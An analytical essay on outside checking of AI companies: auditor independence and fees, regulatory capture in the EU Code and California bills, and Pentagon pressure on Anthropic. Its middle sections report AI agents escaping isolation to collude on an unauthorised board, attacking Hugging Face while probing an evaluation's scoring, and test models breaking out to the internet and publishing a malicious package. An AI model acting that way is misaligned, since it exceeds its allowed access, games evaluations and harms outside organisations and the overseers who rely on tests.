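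Evaluators who work inside a company may become too deferential to it, even when the terms are good. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. People who share offices with a company's employees depend on them for information and may come to see problems the way those employees do. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

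California may go further than voluntary pledges. Newsom's order asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies to check the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

### Two tests of outside checking

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two non-profits investigated: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both published their reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. On 20 July, OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely attackers, so the two non-profits had at most 37 days to investigate and report.

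METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

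Hugging Face could not have discovered this from what it could see of the attack. The investigators presumably needed OpenAI's records of what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. An auditor who can only send queries to a finished model would learn far less. METR's conclusion about motive is also easier to believe than the same statement from OpenAI, which had an interest in making its agents' behavior look less like theft.

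The investigation still had limits. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, so METR probably relied on samples or software for much of the material. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real motives. The three reports agree on the number of attackers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but if all three relied on OpenAI's logs, an error in the logs would appear in all of them. The outsiders also came in after the attack to help explain a known failure, which is easier than finding one the company hasn't noticed.

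An outside firm can also be involved in a failure. In 2026, models reached real companies' systems during evaluations run with Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Mascellino notes that by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems. In one of the cases disclosed in July, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

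UK AISI's own tests also reached the outside world in July, so these accidents don't show that private evaluators are less careful than public ones. They do show that hiring a specialist doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the test network. When a company and an outside firm run a test together, each may assume the other is watching the internet connection. Their contract should specify who is responsible for the connection and who can stop the test.

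The accidents also make independence harder to define. Irregular knows a lot about dangerous cyber tests, so it would be a natural choice to audit how a company runs them. But if it had helped design those tests, it would be auditing its own work, which AB 1405 forbids in the audits it covers. The few firms with the most experience may therefore be ineligible for some of the most important audits.

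### Who pays the auditor?

The best-known warning from financial auditing is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could have afforded to lose Enron as a client. But the partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose, and they approved its accounts.

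One scandal can't show how often fees corrupt auditors, and the wider evidence is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. It suggested that auditors stay honest because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. AI auditors have less reason to fear either, because investors don't yet rely on their reports in the same way and the Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue.

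AI auditors will also have very few clients. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients and would lose one by writing an honest but damaging report. A soft report keeps them all, unless the government re-examines the audit, notices and withdraws the auditor's licence. If the chance of this is q, honesty pays when

n − 1 > (1 − q) × n, or q > 1/n.

An auditor that worked for all six signatories of the Accord would have reason to be honest if the government re-examined more than one in six of its audits. If the auditor had two clients, the government would have to re-examine more than half, and if it had only one, even re-examining every audit would not be enough. Small specialist firms may know the most about AI, but they are also the most exposed to pressure from a client.

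Rules like those in SB 813, which stop the fee from depending on the result, are worthwhile but don't solve this problem, because a company can pay the agreed fee and still hire a different auditor the next year. Anthropic's proposal suggests paying evaluators from government funds or a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's money.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that private auditors could check companies on the government's behalf. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements,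 and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other plants to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A second team can also check a pollution reading by measuring again, but two competent evaluators can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. Repeat checks would therefore work best on factual matters, such as whether the monitoring covered every run. Random assignment has another drawback in AI, because an auditor who had just learned one company's systems might have to start again at another.

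After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but tightened supervision of both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect auditing firms. Under the White House Accord, independent directors receive the auditor's reports, but its clauses don't have them choose the auditor. The Accord also has no equivalent of the inspection board.

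Inspection appears to improve auditing. Some countries didn't let the American board inspect their auditing firms, and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used this to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But inspection hasn't made auditing reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion on some point. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors choose risky ones. Even so, these firms had decades of standards to follow, while AI auditors have almost none.

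Auditors paid from a pool would still depend on companies for access. METR has avoided payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still needs a company's cooperation to examine unreleased models or private logs. Only a legal right of access, like the one in Illinois, prevents a company from turning away an auditor that was too critical last time. Even then, a company can dispute which materials are "reasonably necessary", and somebody has to settle the dispute quickly.

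That job would fall to the agencies that receive or supervise the audits. Re-examining one audit in six would take far fewer officials than auditing every company, but those officials would need to be about as skilled as the auditors and have the same access to company records.

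## Does reliance on companies give them influence over the rules?

Officials who depend on companies for facts can also come to depend on them for ideas about what the law should require. The danger is regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry's influence on policymakers. A law that companies helped to write doesn't meet this definition if it serves the public interest.

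### Five routes to influence

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they compare. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for which safeguards its models need. Other developers published similar policies, and California, New York and Illinois later required large developers to have one. This approach may be sound, but each company decides how strict its own policy is.

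Companies also give advice that nobody else can, such as whether a safeguard is technically feasible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. A company can win such an argument by choosing which facts to mention, without lying.

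Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The prospect of a job can also influence officials, since those who hope to work for a company have a reason not to offend it. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

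A government that wants an industry's products may be lenient with the companies that make them, as RAND researchers expected of federal agencies that buy AI.

### What experts thought in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The table shows the routes the interviewees mentioned most often.

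| Route | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Deference to industry's technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or absent. In the classic economic theory of capture, established firms seek strict rules that keep competitors out, but only three of the experts discussed effects on competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

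The study is a useful record of informed opinion from before most of today's rules existed, but it can't show how much influence each route gave companies. The researchers showed the experts they interviewed a list of possible routes, which may have prompted some answers, and didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether a given law counted as capture.

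### Counting instances

Two later studies tried to measure industry influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms included disregard for existing laws and contentious interpretations of them. These may well be wrongdoing, but a company can break a privacy law without influencing the people who write it.

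The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for than as evidence of how often capture occurs.

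Companies do not appear to be overwhelming American regulators with technical evidence in their comments on AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

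This is good evidence against one theory of capture, in which companies influence officials by flooding them with studies. It is less informative about how much officials depend on what companies know. A developer telling an agency how its own safeguards work has no source to cite, and the agency may be unable to check the claim. Tran and colleagues note that companies have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress, where they have a large advantage over other groups.

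### The EU Code, draft by draft

Successive drafts of a rule provide better evidence, because anyone can compare what companies asked for with what changed. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, did this for the EU's Code of Practice. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. They published their findings on 30 April 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*), before the final text came out.

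They obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states about the second draft. In identical wording, both companies asked to make assessing the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional for providers. They also objected to the copyright measures, which they said would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft gave the companies much of what they wanted, but the final Code did so less consistently.

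| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | Moved to a list of risks for potential consideration | Not one of the four named risks that every signatory must assess, though signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Datasets obtained from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
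| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Build in proportionate technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |

Companies therefore kept their gains on discrimination and datasets but lost ground on infringing output. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the final copyright chapter was significantly stricter than the third draft. Companies had also resisted outside evaluation of their models. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the final Code made outside evaluation mandatory despite earlier talk of removing it. The requirement doesn't apply to a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or to a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

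Companies often got what they asked for, but the record doesn't show why. The chairs may have found their arguments convincing, or other participants may have made the same requests. The procedure gives more cause for suspicion. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received the promised minutes of the workshops for model providers, and that civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had commercial ties to some of the companies the Code would cover. One of the consultants, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, a task in which even unintentional bias could matter.

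Companies could also threaten not to sign the Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati (2025) argue that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which gave companies leverage if they threatened to refuse. They add that a few leading American companies received exclusive access to a late version of the text. A company that threatens not to sign unless a measure is dropped is using its bargaining power rather than advising on whether the measure would work. The Commission could have resisted, since it had the power to adopt the Code without the companies' signatures.

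### California's bills

The large developers disagreed about regulation in California. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the attorney general sue developers, and argued that Congress should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that would have weakened enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. After legislators adopted several of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill mainly about transparency, and Newsom signed it.

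SB 813, the 2026 law on independent verification organisations, is harder to reconcile with the suspicion that the leading developers write the rules. Legislators removed the legal immunity offered in the first version, which was the part of the bill most valuable to industry. It would have been hard for OpenAI to object, because in June it had publicly opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" in federal law.

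In other respects the final text is weaker than what OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed elsewhere. It doesn't provide the common audit standards OpenAI wanted, or the independent funding and freedom to publish that Anthropic proposed for evaluators.

The clearest match is with the software association BSA, which welcomed the removal of the proposed standards commission. This fits what a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a rule in public while an association it belongs to opposes it. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private, so published proposals are an imperfect guide to what companies told legislators about SB 813.

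### What OpenAI wants from Washington

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is the company's blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI accepts a lot of regulation. Large developers would have to

- assess severe risks and publish how they manage them
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- report critical safety incidents
- undergo a yearly compliance audit and periodic technical assessments by outside experts
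- protect employees who report serious concerns
- submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing before public release.

Mandatory testing would go further than any current American law. OpenAI also wants Congress to give CAISI a statutory basis, more money, the power to hire quickly and access to classified computers. The technical assessments would cover internal deployment and progress towards AI systems that speed up AI development, and CAISI would receive the findings. These proposals would reduce the government's dependence on what companies choose to tell it.

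In return, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the company could release the model without penalty. CAISI has recently had staff shortages and turnover among its directors, so this clause could often apply. OpenAI argues that an agency should not take on more than it can handle, and companies do need some protection from endless delay. Congress could still let CAISI extend the deadline once if early tests found a serious danger.

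A company's wording can narrow a rule. OpenAI's blueprint proposes a duty to report incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI could argue that this duty would not cover its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during an evaluation. California's definitions do not depend on whether a model has been released. If Congress copied OpenAI's phrase and overrode the state laws, officials could find it harder to learn about some accidents during testing. OpenAI published the blueprint before the attack, so it can't have chosen the words to conceal the attack. The blueprint is also stricter than state law on one point, because companies would have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even if nobody was hurt.

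OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This is sensible for security, but it would favour companies that can easily arrange an evaluation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that large technology firms tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that these rules then protect them from newcomers. He concludes that legislators should rely mainly on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. Birhane and colleagues also fear such capture, but they conclude that governments should regulate the industry more firmly.

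### Capture or persuasion?

Companies may support a rule because it is a good one. A rule that requires all developers to spend heavily on security benefits those that already do, and it also benefits the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, in recent decades, technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Officials also need information that companies have, and they would write worse rules without it.

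Agreement between a law and a company's wishes is therefore weak evidence of capture. Suppose that captured officials would accept 80% of a company's well-supported requests, and that independent officials would accept 60% because the arguments are good. If the two kinds of official were equally likely to begin with, three such requests accepted in a row would raise the probability of capture only from 50% to

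0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.6³) ≈ 70%.

Accepting a company's request is stronger evidence of capture when there was no good reason for the request. If captured officials would accept 60% of such requests and independent officials only 10%, a single acceptance would raise the probability of capture from 50% to 86%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why investigators should concentrate on the quality of the arguments that officials accepted.

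To judge that quality, outsiders need to see what each side submitted and why the drafters made each major change. With that record, they could check whether equally good arguments from civil society had the same success, and whether a change followed new evidence or a threat to withdraw. The EU published its drafts but not enough of this record, so nobody can settle the dispute over the discrimination clause.

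Officials can also test companies' claims against what happens later. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google first said it couldn't handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" but now processes hundreds of thousands of deletions a year. If companies say a safeguard is impossible and then adopt it easily once the law requires it, officials should give their next such claim less weight. They should also pay more attention to a company whose warnings prove correct.

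Even where companies influenced the rules, the changes may not have caused harm. If the final Code had still required companies to assess the risk of discrimination, they might have found serious problems, or they might have filled in more forms to little effect. To find out, investigators would have to compare outcomes under stricter and weaker rules, which they can do only after several jurisdictions have enforced their rules for some years.

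### When the government puts pressure on a company

Governments also have influence over companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The two sides failed to agree in February 2026, after officials had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law President Biden had used to require safety reports from developers.

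On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms it associates with foreign adversaries. Anthropic could lose more than its contract, because the label would require defence contractors to stop using its models in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

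Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, but together they left the company shut out of Pentagon contracts while allowing it to keep working with other agencies.

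The government has a legitimate interest in choosing its suppliers. A military that relies on a model may reasonably refuse to let a company decide which lawful operations the model can support, and the government could have ended its contract with Anthropic for that reason. The designation went much further and affected Anthropic's business with other firms.

Such pressure could make companies less willing to share information. When a developer tells officials exactly what its model can do, they also learn how useful it would be to the military, and so what they would gain by forcing the company to supply it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act makes this worse, because a company might fear that officials would later use a safety report filed under that law to help them commandeer its model.

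So far there is little public evidence that companies have stopped sharing. After the designation, Anthropic still gave American officials access to its models and told the State Department about the false visa applications. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, apparently because Washington wanted it to. This suggests that US government pressure made Anthropic more careful to cooperate with Washington and limited its freedom to cooperate with other governments.

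But outsiders can see only whether a company grants access or files a notice, not whether an engineer mentions an early doubt to a government tester. A company under threat has most reason to stop volunteering such doubts, and it could do so without breaking any agreement. Anthropic's dispute was about how the military could use its models, so it gives companies more reason for caution in discussing military uses than accidents. Congress could reduce the remaining fear by barring the Pentagon from using safety reports in decisions about contracts or supply chain risks, except where a report reveals a real threat to military systems.
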